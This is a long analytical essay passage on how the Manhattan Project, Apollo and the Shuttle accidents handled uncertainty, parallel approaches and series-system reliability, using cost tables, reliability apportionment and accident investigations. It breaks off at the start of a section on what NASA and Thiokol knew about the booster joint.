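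The discovery of fission was public, so several countries started with the same knowledge. Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had made the discovery, was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. France fell in 1940. Britain had the best early calculations but not the resources, and Japan ran short of materials. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, after an effort that may have employed 600,000 people and had help from spies inside the American project. Wellerstein (2013) argues in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that Germany failed mainly because it never moved from laboratory work to industrial production, and less because of any gaps in its physicists' understanding. The countries differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but knowing about fission was clearly not enough to get any of them a bomb.

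### The scale of the work

In November 1941 an American committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. The project eventually spent more than ten times that on its uranium plants. Wellerstein gives the costs up to the end of 1945:

| Site or activity | Main job | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 | $1,188 million | 63% |
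| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | Uranium, graphite and others | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | Research, overheads, heavy water | $134 million | 7% |

The total of $1.89 billion was a little under 1% of US spending on the war. Gosling puts the cost at $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but the official monthly accounts reach that figure only at the end of 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* uses the same site figures and calculates an average of $5 billion per bomb in 1996 prices. That average is a little misleading, because almost three-quarters of the money was spent on plants that could keep producing material for more bombs.

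Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, cites a formerly secret personnel report that records a peak of 125,310 workers in June 1944. Many more people took part in total because turnover was high, with about a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford leaving every month. Assuming steady turnover and few rehires, he estimates that around 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or about one American in 250. Los Alamos, the most famous site, employed a couple of thousand at most.

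Bohr had thought that nobody could make a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. When he saw the project, he reportedly told a colleague that the Americans had done just that.

### Why nobody could pick the right route in advance

Most of that factory existed to separate uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so ordinary chemical reactions cannot separate them, and their masses differ by only about 1%. With the best laboratory instrument of 1940, separating one gram would have taken 27,000 years.

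Scientists had several ideas for separating uranium-235 faster. An electromagnetic plant would send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. Gaseous diffusion would pass a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules get through slightly more easily. A centrifuge would separate the molecules by spinning the gas. Another route avoided separating isotopes. In early 1941 the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley had identified plutonium, a new element that a nuclear reactor could make from the plentiful uranium-238. Plutonium also undergoes fission, and chemists can separate it from uranium because it is a different element.

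Expert opinion about these routes kept changing. The centrifuge received much of the early American funding. The MAUD Committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the rest, including plutonium. In autumn 1942 the American scientists in charge considered relying entirely on the electromagnetic method, until James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, talked them out of it. A few weeks later a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first. The chemical company DuPont, which Groves wanted to run the plutonium work, thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely.

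In May 1942 Conant wrote that the methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could easily make one of them six months or a year slower than another. Anyone who dropped some of them at that stage might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The committee in charge recommended pushing ahead with all of them.

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took over the project that September, soon asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate of the material needed for each bomb was. He expected an answer like 25% or 50%, but they told him it was correct to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

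Groves did drop one method. In November 1942 the project cancelled its experimental centrifuges because vibration kept breaking them. Centrifuges became the standard way to enrich uranium only decades later. Reactors need a material that slows neutrons down, and in case graphite turned out to be unsuitable, the project also built plants to make heavy water, at a cost of $27 million. Graphite worked, and the heavy water was hardly used during the war.

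### How rival plants became a production line

To save time, Groves skipped the pilot plants that would normally have come between the laboratory and the factory. As a result, in late 1943 the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge had leaking vacuum tanks, failed welds, and magnets short-circuited by rust and sediment in their cooling oil. Groves shut down the first production unit in December and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The gaseous diffusion plant was in worse trouble, since nobody could yet make a good enough barrier for it. By mid-1944 even the British, who had recommended gaseous diffusion, had given up on it.

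In late summer 1943 the project's leaders gave up on having the diffusion plant produce fully enriched uranium and dropped its most troublesome section. The diffusion plant would now enrich the uranium part of the way, and the electromagnetic plant would finish enriching it.

Then J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, suggested adding thermal diffusion, in which the lighter form of uranium collects near the hot wall of a tall pipe. Philip Abelson was using this method to separate uranium for the Navy, but the project's advisers had rejected it because it would take too long to make a major contribution. Oppenheimer saw that it could still provide slightly enriched starting material for the other plants. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to start up a plant with 2,142 columns, about twenty times as many as Abelson had. The plant cost $16 million, about 1% of the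 project's spending.

By spring 1945 uranium was passing through the thermal, gaseous and electromagnetic plants in turn. The electromagnetic plant could also start from natural uranium, so a failure at either of the other two would have reduced its output but not stopped it. Nothing could have replaced the electromagnetic plant in time.

Lenfle (2011) argues in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that the plants could be combined because they all made the same product at different levels of enrichment, so one plant's output could be another's input. His claim that nobody had to change how any plant worked seems too strong, because Gosling describes extensive redesign of the electromagnetic equipment to take slightly enriched material. Still, the common product made the combination possible, and rivals with less in common could not have been joined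 this way.

### The crisis of July 1944

Los Alamos had to turn the material into a weapon. Its scientists put most of their effort into a gun design, which adapted familiar artillery methods and which they expected to work with either uranium or plutonium. They concentrated on the plutonium version because it was harder and, once solved, would need only small changes to work with uranium. A small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer worked on an alternative called implosion. According to the Department of Energy's online history, he did his early tests "in relative obscurity".

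The laboratory's first plutonium samples were tiny and came from a particle accelerator. In spring 1944 it received the first plutonium from a reactor, and measurements showed that its atoms split spontaneously about five times as often as those in the earlier samples. In a reactor, some plutonium absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, a form that splits readily by itself. The neutrons it released would have set off a gun-type bomb too early, and the bomb would have fizzled. On 17 July the project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun.

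The decision left the project with a design for a uranium bomb but not yet enough uranium to build it. The project was also building a plant at Hanford to produce plutonium, for which it had no workable bomb design. According to the Department of Energy's account, implosion "looked like a long shot".

Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks. The physicist Robert Bacher led a new division to design the implosion bomb, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky led another to work on its explosives. Conant transferred scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge and hired every machinist he could find. The day after the decision to cancel the plutonium gun, Oppenheimer told Groves that the measurements were new and might have been misinterpreted, so work on the gun should stop in a way that let the laboratory resume it within a month.

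Los Alamos could change so quickly because it already had people who understood implosion. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann had visited and suggested improvements that persuaded Oppenheimer to give the idea more support. By July 1944, work on the uranium gun was also far enough along that many of its staff could move to other work. It also helped that Oppenheimer had insisted that scientists talk freely across the laboratory, including at a weekly meeting for all scientific staff. Elsewhere in the project, many workers did not know what they were making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

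### Which parts were parallel and which were in series

Los Alamos had two possible materials and two possible designs, and it needed one of each that would work together. Suppose that each material had an even chance of arriving in time, that each design had an even chance of working, and that all four were independent. These figures are invented, but any estimate made in 1943 would also have been a guess. If both designs suited both materials, the chance of at least one working bomb would be 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The table shows how much that chance falls once plutonium is ruled out for the gun, and how much the chance would have fallen if Los Alamos had worked only on the gun.

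| Designs in progress | Gun suits both materials | Gun suits uranium only |
|---|---|---|
| Gun only | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Gun and implosion | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Until July 1944, uranium and plutonium looked like independent routes to a bomb, but the plans for both relied mainly on the gun design. If the project had been working only on the gun, the news that it would not work with plutonium would have reduced the chance of success by a third. Because the project was also working on implosion, the reduction was about a ninth.

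Within each route, a failure at any step would have wasted the rest. For plutonium, the reactors had to run, the chemists had to extract the plutonium by remote control because the material was so radioactive, and Los Alamos had to make it into a bomb. This route nearly failed at the first step. In September 1944 the first Hanford reactor started up and ran for about three hours at higher power than any earlier chain reaction. Its power then began to fall, and by the next evening it had stopped. The following morning it restarted by itself, then faded again.

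The cause was xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons. The much smaller reactor at Oak Ridge had been running since November 1943 without revealing the problem. Two more reactors of the same type were planned for Hanford, but they would not have been useful backups because all three would have had the same fault. DuPont's engineers had built many more fuel tubes into the reactor than the physicists had asked for, although some scientists complained of excessive caution. Filling the extra tubes with uranium gave the reactor enough neutrons to overcome the xenon.

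The uranium and plutonium routes both depended on the theory of the chain reaction, support from the White House, and aircraft that could deliver the bombs, and none of these had a backup. Each bomb was also a series system, in which the explosives, the electronics and the nuclear material all had to work at the same moment, with no chance of repair.

Groves was reluctant to use scarce plutonium in a test, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that implosion was too uncertain to rely on without one. On 16 July 1945, almost a year after the plutonium gun was abandoned, the device exploded in the New Mexico desert in a test called Trinity. The designers of the uranium bomb were confident enough in it to skip a full test. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August and dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. About 210,000 people died in the two cities by the end of the year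 or soon after.

Trinity proved that an implosion bomb could work, but a single success is weak evidence of reliability. A design that worked only half the time would have an even chance of passing one test. The implosion bomb dropped on Nagasaki also worked, but a design that worked 70% of the time would succeed twice in a row about half the time.

### Was it engineering rather than physics?

In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argues that the atomic bomb was much more a feat of engineering than of physics. He cites Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos and also called it mostly engineering. Jogalekar says physicists had worked out the essentials of the theory by summer 1942, and what remained was mainly separating uranium, building factories and managing people. He objects to calls for a "Manhattan Project"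 for goals such as mapping the brain, where scientists do not yet understand what they are working on. People have since used the same label for work on AI alignment.

The spending supports him, since about 80% of the money went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Oppenheimer similarly told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Spending is a poor measure of importance in a series system, though. Los Alamos cost only 4% of the total, but without it nobody could have used the material the plants produced.

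The events of 1944 are harder for Jogalekar to explain. The plutonium gun failed because of a physical property of a new material, which careful construction could not have fixed. Jogalekar acknowledges that implosion was the project's second great problem but describes it mainly as a job for precision explosives and electronics. It also required the Los Alamos physicists to understand how fluids behave under extreme pressure, which few of them knew well, and Lenfle concludes that the knowledge they needed was "almost non-existent" when they started. The xenon in the Hanford reactor was another unexpected physical effect that appeared in what looked like an engineering phase.

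Jogalekar is right that the goal was clear and that most of the work after 1942 was engineering. But the engineering kept revealing new physics, and the project would have lost its plutonium route if its scientists had been unable to respond. Fission was the one irreplaceable discovery, and integration then required many smaller, unplanned discoveries.

### What one programme can show

The project was already a textbook example in research management. In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used it to argue for trying several approaches at once. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969), Abernathy and Rosenbloom summarised the argument that parallel approaches can provide better information, keep options open and protect against failure. RAND researchers also found that the benefit of adding another attempt falls quickly after the first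 three or four, as the arithmetic of parallel systems would suggest.

Lenfle thinks this literature is incomplete because it treats parallel work as a race in which managers eventually pick a winner from the original entrants. The Manhattan Project started that way and had reached a dead end by mid-1944. Its leaders got out by combining the rival uranium plants, adding thermal diffusion, which they had earlier rejected, and moving people from the gun to implosion. On his reading, parallel work helped mainly by giving them lines of work they could rearrange when their plans failed.

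He calls the conditions "unforeseeable uncertainty", meaning that people cannot even list what might go wrong. The term fits the xenon better than the plutonium crisis, because Seaborg had already warned that reactor-made plutonium might contain plutonium-240, and the scientists were waiting for a sample large enough to measure. A backup is easier to justify for a known danger than for one nobody has thought of, and the history provides less evidence about the second case.

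Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project because it was famous for this strategy, and the project succeeded, so his study cannot show how often parallel work fails or how often a project does just as well by choosing one approach early. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) compares the bomb with Polaris, the US Navy's submarine-launched missile, which also succeeded, although its managers concentrated on controlling the design process instead of exploring several solutions at once.

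The war also made the strategy affordable. Groves had almost unlimited money, the president's support and priority access to much of American industry. When the electromagnetic plant needed more copper than the country could spare, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for its magnets. Lenfle argues that these conditions do not weaken his findings, because they gave the leaders the freedom to try many strategies. That may be true of his findings about what parallel work can do, but it doesn't show that the approach would be worthwhile for a programme that could afford only one plant.

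The project also had a theory good enough to calculate from. The early estimates were very rough, and in spring 1945 the theorists at Los Alamos expected the first bomb to be equivalent to about 5,000 tons of TNT, less than a third of what Trinity produced. But physicists knew from the theory which quantities to measure, and they had used it to predict a chain reaction correctly before anyone had seen one.

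Finally, a test could settle the project's main question in a few seconds. Trinity showed that a bomb would explode when its makers wanted it to, but it could not show that a bomb would never explode unintentionally. On the flight to Hiroshima, the weapons officer William Parsons waited until after take-off to finish arming the uranium bomb, in case the plane crashed on the runway.

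## Apollo: how a programme made every part work

Unlike a bomb, which has to go off once, a Moon landing needed rockets, computers, engines, parachutes and people to work in the right order for eight days or more, with a crew on board throughout. When President Kennedy proposed the landing in May 1961, the United States had put one person in space, for 15 minutes. But the basic science was already known, including the formula for how much propellant a given change of speed requires. Apollo therefore shows fairly clearly what it takes to make a series system work when no discovery in physics is needed.

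### The choice of route

The closest thing Apollo had to a key idea was its way of getting to the Moon. The obvious plan, direct ascent, was to land one large spacecraft on the Moon and fly it home, which required a rocket much bigger than any under construction. Wernher von Braun, who led the design of NASA's Saturn rockets, at first preferred to launch the spacecraft in two pieces and join them in Earth orbit. Under a third plan, lunar orbit rendezvous, the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took two astronauts down. The top half of the lander would bring them back to the main ship and then be abandoned.

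The rocket equation explains the appeal. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed v, then to change its own speed by Δv the rocket needs

starting mass = final mass × e^(Δv/v).

Landing from lunar orbit took a velocity change of about 2.1 kilometres per second, and returning to orbit took about 1.85, with engine exhaust leaving at about 3.05. Anything that made the round trip therefore had to start at about 3.65 times its final mass, even before counting tanks and engines. The command module, the cone in which the crew returned to Earth, weighed about 5.5 tonnes. Leaving it in orbit saved almost 15 tonnes of propellant, about the weight of the loaded lander on Apollo 11.

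John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory, argued for this plan against colleagues who thought it reckless, and NASA adopted it in July 1962. Others had described the idea before him, including the theorist Yuri Kondratyuk decades earlier.

Lunar orbit rendezvous settled the size of the rocket, because it let one Saturn V launch a whole mission. It also split the spacecraft into two vehicles that different companies could design. The lander would never re-enter the Earth's atmosphere, so it needed no heat shield or streamlining. But when NASA chose the plan, nobody had joined two spacecraft in orbit, and NASA did not manage it until March 1966. The plan also added a new danger, because two astronauts would be stranded if their lander could not get back to the main ship. NASA could probably have reached the Moon by another route, later and at greater cost, but any route would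 have needed a heat shield to bring the crew home. The Soviet Union also chose lunar orbit rendezvous but never landed anyone on the Moon.

### Dividing up a target

NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) gives two targets for a landing mission, a 0.90 chance of success and a 0.999 chance that the crew would survive. Engineers divided the success target among the parts of the vehicle, a step they call apportionment. Because the mission needed every part to work, the parts' reliabilities had to multiply to 0.90. The table compares NASA's goals with the figures that the contracts supported in mid-1965.

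| Part of the vehicle | Goal | Supported by contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V first stage | 0.95 | 0.907 |
| Saturn V second stage | 0.95 | 0.916 |
| Saturn V third stage | 0.95 | 0.941 |
| Rocket's guidance unit | 0.99 | 0.992 |
| Command and service module (main ship) | 0.96 | 0.964 |
| Lunar module (lander) | 0.98 | 0.987 |
| All six | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The reliability goals for the rocket's six parts were too low to meet the overall target of 0.90, since meeting all of them would give only 0.80. The contracts set a lower total, so the rocket would have missed its target even if each company had just met its contract. NASA put the contract total at 0.73, though the figures multiply to nearer 0.74. Most of the drop from 0.80 came from a mismatch between companies. The planners of the first and third stages had assumed engines that worked 99.9% of the time, but the engine contracts, to judge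 by the totals, required only about 99%. The first stage had five engines, so the chance that all five worked fell from 0.995 to 0.951.

Engineers then divided each vehicle's reliability target among its systems. The lander's guidance and control system had a target of 0.9907, which accounted for about 70% of the lander's allowed failures. The ascent engine had a target of 0.999961, or one failure in about 25,000 flights.

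Crew safety was harder to divide among the systems. If one system failed and the crew turned back, a different system could fail on the way home and kill them. The analysts saw no sensible way to attribute the deaths to either system, so they modelled the mission as a whole, in 27 phases, most with an escape plan. They estimated the probability of crew survival at 0.96, or one crew lost in 25 missions, which was 40 times the risk NASA had set as its goal.

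All these numbers were allowances, not measurements. They also left out the launch-site equipment, the tracking stations and the crew's own mistakes.

### Millions of parts

Jerome Lederer, who directed safety for NASA's crewed flights, estimated before Apollo 8 that the rocket and spacecraft together had 5.6 million parts. If 99.9% of them worked, 5,600 would still fail. If the mission had needed every part to work, a 90% chance of success would have required each one to fail less than once in 50 million flights, which no manufacturer could have promised. Most parts therefore had to be able to fail without much consequence.

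Flight experience suggests that Apollo missions could succeed despite many faults. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, a 1971 NASA volume, George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme, reports between 8 and 38 faults on each of the first five crewed flights, 116 in all. All five flights met their objectives.

### Spares, and the places without them

Apollo's designers tried to ensure that no single failure would kill a crew member or stop the mission, and that a second failure in the same area would still let the crew get home (Kleinknecht, *Design Principles Stressing Simplicity*). The main ship had three fuel cells to make electricity, and any one of them could bring it back. Valves needed more care because they can stick open or shut. Two valves on one pipe protect against one sticking open, while two pipes with a valve each protect against one sticking shut, so designers combined both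 arrangements.

The lander had two guidance systems with different hardware and software, so a programming error in one would not also appear in the other. This protected against common-cause failure, although Kleinknecht says that was not the main reason for making them different.

NASA considered letting astronauts make repairs in flight but dropped the idea because the extra connectors and test points would have made the spacecraft less reliable. Instead, specialists on the ground diagnosed faults using about 330 channels of data from the spacecraft.

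Some parts had no spare, including the lander's ascent engine, the main ship's heat shield, and the large engine that took the main ship out of lunar orbit. Duplicates would have weighed too much, so designers made these parts as simple as they could. The ascent engine had no pumps, because pressurised helium pushed the propellants in, and no ignition system, because the two propellants burned on contact. It could not swivel, and its thrust was fixed.

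The first contractor for the ascent engine still could not get the fuel to burn steadily, so in 1967 NASA paid a second company, Rocketdyne, to develop its own injector, the plate that sprays the propellants into the chamber. NASA chose Rocketdyne's version in 1968. The engine had no backup in flight, but NASA had developed two injectors in parallel, much as Groves had pursued parallel routes with uranium. A later NASA study of lunar missions concluded that a spare ascent engine would probably not cut the risk much, because most failures would start in the propellant supply that both engines would share.

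Less famous parts could be just as critical. Before the first flight of the smaller Saturn IB rocket, analysts ranked the ten most critical items in each of four sections of the vehicle. Half of the 40 items concerned propulsion, and about half of those were valves. Much of the rest were gyroscopes, batteries, relays and switches.

### Testing on the ground

Low thought the amount of testing did more than anything else to make the spacecraft reliable. Engineers tested the design by dropping the parachutes 40 times and crashing command modules into water 52 times and onto land 48 times. To find bad workmanship, technicians also shook, heated and cooled each component that was otherwise ready to install. About 5% failed the vibration test and 10.3% failed the temperature test. Low wrote that if those failures had happened in flight, NASA would probably still have been waiting for its first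 landing.

However, testing could not show that the targets had been met. Engineers ran the complete ascent propulsion system for 153 minutes in full-scale tests, equal to about 22 lift-offs from the Moon. Even if every run had been perfect, an engine that failed 13% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of getting through 22 lift-offs without a failure. To show a failure rate of one in 25,000 with the same confidence, engineers would have needed around 75,000 firings without a failure.

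NASA's confidence therefore depended on explaining each failure it found. *Apollo Spacecraft Reliability Program Control*, by J. H. Levine, who headed the reliability branch at the Houston spacecraft centre, describes a policy of relying less on reliability figures alone and of never flying with an unresolved failure. On Apollo 10 the temperature of a fuel cell began to swing. The swings did no harm, but nobody could be sure they would stay small. Before Apollo 11 left two months later, engineers had reproduced the effect, shown that the swings could not grow beyond a certain size and written a procedure to stop them.

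### Testing all the stages at once

In autumn 1963 George Mueller, the new head of crewed flight at NASA, asked two experienced colleagues to assess the schedule. They gave the programme about one chance in ten of landing by the end of the decade.

Von Braun's engineers normally tested a rocket from the bottom up. They flew the first stage with dummy stages on top, then replaced the dummies one flight at a time, so that when something broke they knew where to look. In November Mueller ordered them to fly the first Saturn V with every stage live and a working spacecraft on top, an approach called all-up testing.

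Testing the rocket with a live stage instead of a dummy sounded reckless to veteran rocket engineers, according to von Braun in *Saturn the Giant*, but they could not fault the reasoning. A dummy stage full of water would be much shorter than a real one full of liquid hydrogen, so the test rocket would bend and fly differently. If the engineers filled the dummy with hydrogen to make it realistic, they might as well burn the hydrogen in flight.

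The benefit of all-up testing depends on how reliable the stages already are. If each of three stages has a 0.9 chance of working, all three work on 73% of flights, and engineers usually learn from one launch what would have taken three under the old method. If each has only a 0.5 chance, half the flights end before the second stage starts. All-up testing therefore made sense only after extensive ground testing. It also helped that the earlier Saturn I had flown ten times without losing a rocket, when officials had expected half to fail.

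The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967, on the uncrewed Apollo 4. The second, on Apollo 6 in April 1968, shook violently lengthwise. Part of the structure around the lander's compartment broke away, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine failed to restart.

One cause was a thin fuel line that had passed its ground tests. On the ground, air liquefied on the cold line and damped its vibration. In a vacuum, without the liquid air, the line shook until it broke. The second engine to stop was working properly, but someone had crossed two wires, so the command to shut off the failing engine's oxygen went to its neighbour.

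If NASA had relied on Apollo 4's success alone, it would have put a crew on a rocket with these faults. Engineers fixed them, and the third Saturn V took three astronauts into lunar orbit that December.

### Connections and changes

Crossed wires are an interface problem, a fault in how parts connect. NASA wrote interface control documents, which fixed what passed between two pieces of hardware, and tried to keep those connections few. Only 36 wires joined the lander to the main ship, and about 100 joined the spacecraft to the rocket. Low wrote that one person could understand the whole connection between rocket and spacecraft, but that ten times as many wires would probably have required a hundred or perhaps a thousand times as many people.

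Keeping the vehicles separate helped on Apollo 12, when lightning struck the rocket twice in the first minute of flight. The strikes knocked the main ship's fuel cells off line and disrupted its guidance system, but the Saturn V had its own guidance computer, which kept steering.

Apollo also needed strict control of changes. A small improvement to one part can invalidate every test the old version passed and disrupt a neighbouring part that nobody thought to check. From June 1967 a Configuration Control Board decided on all significant changes to the spacecraft. By July 1969 it had met 90 times, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. The changes it considered ranged from a new hatch to a small piece of plastic for the astronauts' ballpoint pens. Low had weaker proposals rejected beforehand, which partly explains the high approval rate.

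The companies did not welcome every part of NASA's integration effort. NASA had hired General Electric (GE) to help integrate the spacecraft and rocket. According to the history *Command Modules and Program Changes*, GE's engineers complained in 1962 that NASA staff barely understood their role. Boeing and Chrysler, which built Saturn stages, did not want GE's engineers to visit unannounced.

### The estimates NASA stopped making

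Robert Lusser, who had derived the product law from the failures of the V-1, later joined von Braun's team in Alabama. Jones (2015) says in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* that Lusser concluded from his calculations that Apollo would fail, announced this and went home to Germany.

Jones reports even gloomier figures in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. He writes that one NASA analysis put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", and that the agency's administrator feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Another estimate he cites had 30 astronauts dying for every three who came back.

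These figures are second-hand. NASA's guide to probabilistic risk assessment uses the words "legend has it" when describing the very low estimate. The surviving 1965 calculation gives 0.73, which is disappointing but far above 5%.

A very low estimate of the chance of success is easy to produce, though, and *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) attributes such estimates to cautious inputs. Suppose a mission needs all 1,000 of its parts to work, and each fails once in a thousand flights. The chance of success is 0.37. An analyst who triples every failure rate to be safe gets 0.05, because the added caution compounds across all the parts.

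Jones, by contrast, thinks the frightening early estimates, together with the Apollo 1 fire, pushed engineers into the effort that made Apollo safe. On that view, the later successes do not prove the estimates wrong, because engineers had since changed the system. In both accounts, NASA turned to failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace what would follow. That method finds weak points well, but it does not measure how likely they are to fail, a gap that mattered later in the Space Shuttle programme.

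### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their spacecraft on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. A fire started, probably from a fault in the wiring or equipment, and spread quickly through netting, foam and other materials. The hatch opened inwards, the pressure inside held it shut, and all three men died.

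The rocket had no propellant in it, so nobody had classed the rehearsal as dangerous. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said that "none of us gave any serious consideration to a fire in the spacecraft". Yet pure-oxygen fires had killed people before, and a NASA flight-safety review (2018) lists a fire nine months earlier in a test of Apollo's environmental control system.

Spare parts did not help in the Apollo 1 fire, because it reached everything in the cabin at once. The list of dangers was incomplete. Even a careful analysis of how each component might fail can miss a hazard that arises from a combination, such as oxygen and flammable material in the same cabin.

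NASA flew no crew for 21 months after the Apollo 1 fire. Engineers replaced most of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the launch pad. The new hatch had about 400 parts, and one astronaut could open it outwards in less than ten seconds with a single movement of the arm.

### Apollo 13

In April 1970 Apollo 13 was two days into its flight, on its way to the third landing, when one of the main ship's two oxygen tanks burst. Five years earlier, the spacecraft's builder had told the tank's supplier that equipment at the launch site would use 65 volts, but the safety switches on the tank's heater were designed for 28. Nobody changed the switches, and nobody at either company or at NASA noticed. Before the launch, technicians had trouble emptying the tank, so they ran its heater for about eight hours. The switches welded shut, and the heat ruined the insulation on wires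 inside the tank. When the crew turned on a fan in flight, the wires sparked.

The ship had two oxygen tanks and three fuel cells, but the tanks sat close together, and when one exploded it damaged the other. All three fuel cells needed oxygen, so they all failed.

The lander saved the crew. Its designers had built it to keep two people alive for about two days, and it kept three alive for almost four. Its descent engine put the joined ships on course for home. Engineers had partly foreseen this use, since their 1965 reliability model included the lander's engine as a backup for the main engine on most of the outward flight. Other parts of the rescue were improvised. The two vehicles had very few connections, and nobody had planned for the lander to use the main ship's canisters for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Those canisters were square and the lander's were round, so the crew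 adapted the square ones with plastic bags, hoses, cardboard and tape.

NASA then removed the fans and added a third oxygen tank in a separate compartment, a spare battery and an emergency water supply.

The crew were lucky in the timing. If the tank had burst on Apollo 8, which carried no lander, or after two of the astronauts had landed and used much of their lander's supplies, all three would almost certainly have died.

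### Systems management, money and luck

Apollo attempted seven landings and made six, the last in December 1972. All nine crews that flew to the Moon came home. If the chance of a successful landing had been 5%, the probability of six or more successes in seven attempts would have been one in ten million. NASA's figure of 0.73 would produce such a record about 40% of the time, and its goal of 0.90 about 85%. The crews' survival is even weaker evidence of whether NASA met its safety goal. With one chance in 25 of losing each crew, all nine would still return 69% of the time. SpaceRef, which counts Apollo 1 and also includes the later Skylab and Apollo-Soyuz flights, puts the rate of fatal failure at 1 in 16, or 1 in 8 if Apollo 13 counts as a failure.

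In *The Secret of Apollo* (2002), the historian Stephen Johnson argues that the decisive factor was systems management, a set of procedures that NASA adopted from the US Air Force's ballistic missile programmes. Mueller brought in General Samuel Phillips, who had run the Minuteman missile programme, and Phillips introduced formal reviews, schedules and control of changes. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, often said that the technology was within reach and that organising the skills was harder, according to the agency's *Managing the Moon Program*.

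Johnson's best evidence is a comparison of two European rockets. In the 1960s several European countries built Europa, with a British first stage, a French second and a German third, under an organisation with little power over those countries. It never put a satellite into orbit. The French space agency was firmly in charge of its successor, Ariane, which became a success.

Europa also had a small fraction of Apollo's money, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of management from that of funding. Apollo cost about $25 billion at the time and employed around 400,000 people at its peak. *If we can send a man to the Moon…* lists lavish spending, an urgent deadline and a concrete technological goal among the necessary conditions for such a programme. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, had less money, and the rival design bureaux would not work together. Its builders never fired the complete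 first stage on the ground, and all four launches failed in that stage.

Jones lists "good luck" among the causes of Apollo 11's success, along with hard work and attention to reliability. Money paid for the tests, the spare hardware and the second injector. It did not protect against a hazard that nobody had written down, and the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew came within months of the peak in NASA's budget.

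## Space Shuttle accident investigations: how one part destroyed the whole

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and everyone on board died on two of those flights. Challenger broke up in January 1986 after a rubber seal leaked, and Columbia broke up in February 2003 after a piece of foam made a hole in its wing. Investigators had wreckage, flight data, memos and sworn testimony, so the two accidents show in unusual detail how the failure of one part can destroy a series system.

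The crew rode in the orbiter, a winged craft with three main engines. A large external tank fed those engines with liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Two solid-fuel boosters, attached to the tank, supplied most of the thrust for the first two minutes. While the boosters burned, nobody could shut them down and the crew could not escape.

### Challenger: from a cold seal to the loss of the vehicle

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made each booster in steel segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 millimetres thick, ran all the way round the booster to seal each joint between segments. The second ring was a backup for the first, and a layer of putty was supposed to keep the hot gas away from both.

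When a booster ignited, the pressure inside bent the steel and widened the gap at the first ring by up to 0.7 millimetres in about 0.6 seconds. To keep the joint sealed, the ring had to spring outwards as fast as the gap opened, or gas had to get behind it and push it into the gap.

The air temperature at launch on 28 January 1986 was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch. Investigators estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was about 28°F (−2°C). The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes their tests, in which a squashed O-ring sprang back five times as fast at 75°F as at 30°F. Earlier flights had also stretched the reused steel segments, which left an average gap of only 0.1 millimetres. The ring was probably pressed against all three walls of its groove, so gas could not easily get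 behind it.

Cameras recorded a puff of smoke from the joint 0.7 seconds after ignition. More puffs followed at about the rate the booster was flexing, then stopped. The leak may have continued unseen, or burnt debris may have plugged it until strong winds shook the vehicle. At 59 seconds a flame appeared. It hit the external tank and a strut that held the booster in place, and by 65 seconds hydrogen was leaking from the tank. At 72 seconds the strut gave way and the booster swung round. A second later the tank collapsed, its contents burned almost explosively, and the force of the air tore the orbiter apart.

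The Commission found that no other part of the Shuttle had contributed to the accident. The main engines worked properly until the end and began to shut themselves down when their fuel supply failed.

The two O-rings were designed as a parallel system, but they had a common-cause failure because the cold slowed both and the bending of the joint widened the gap at both. The economist Michael Kremer later named his "O-ring theory" of production after this seal. In the theory, one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others.

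### What NASA and Thiokol knew about the joint

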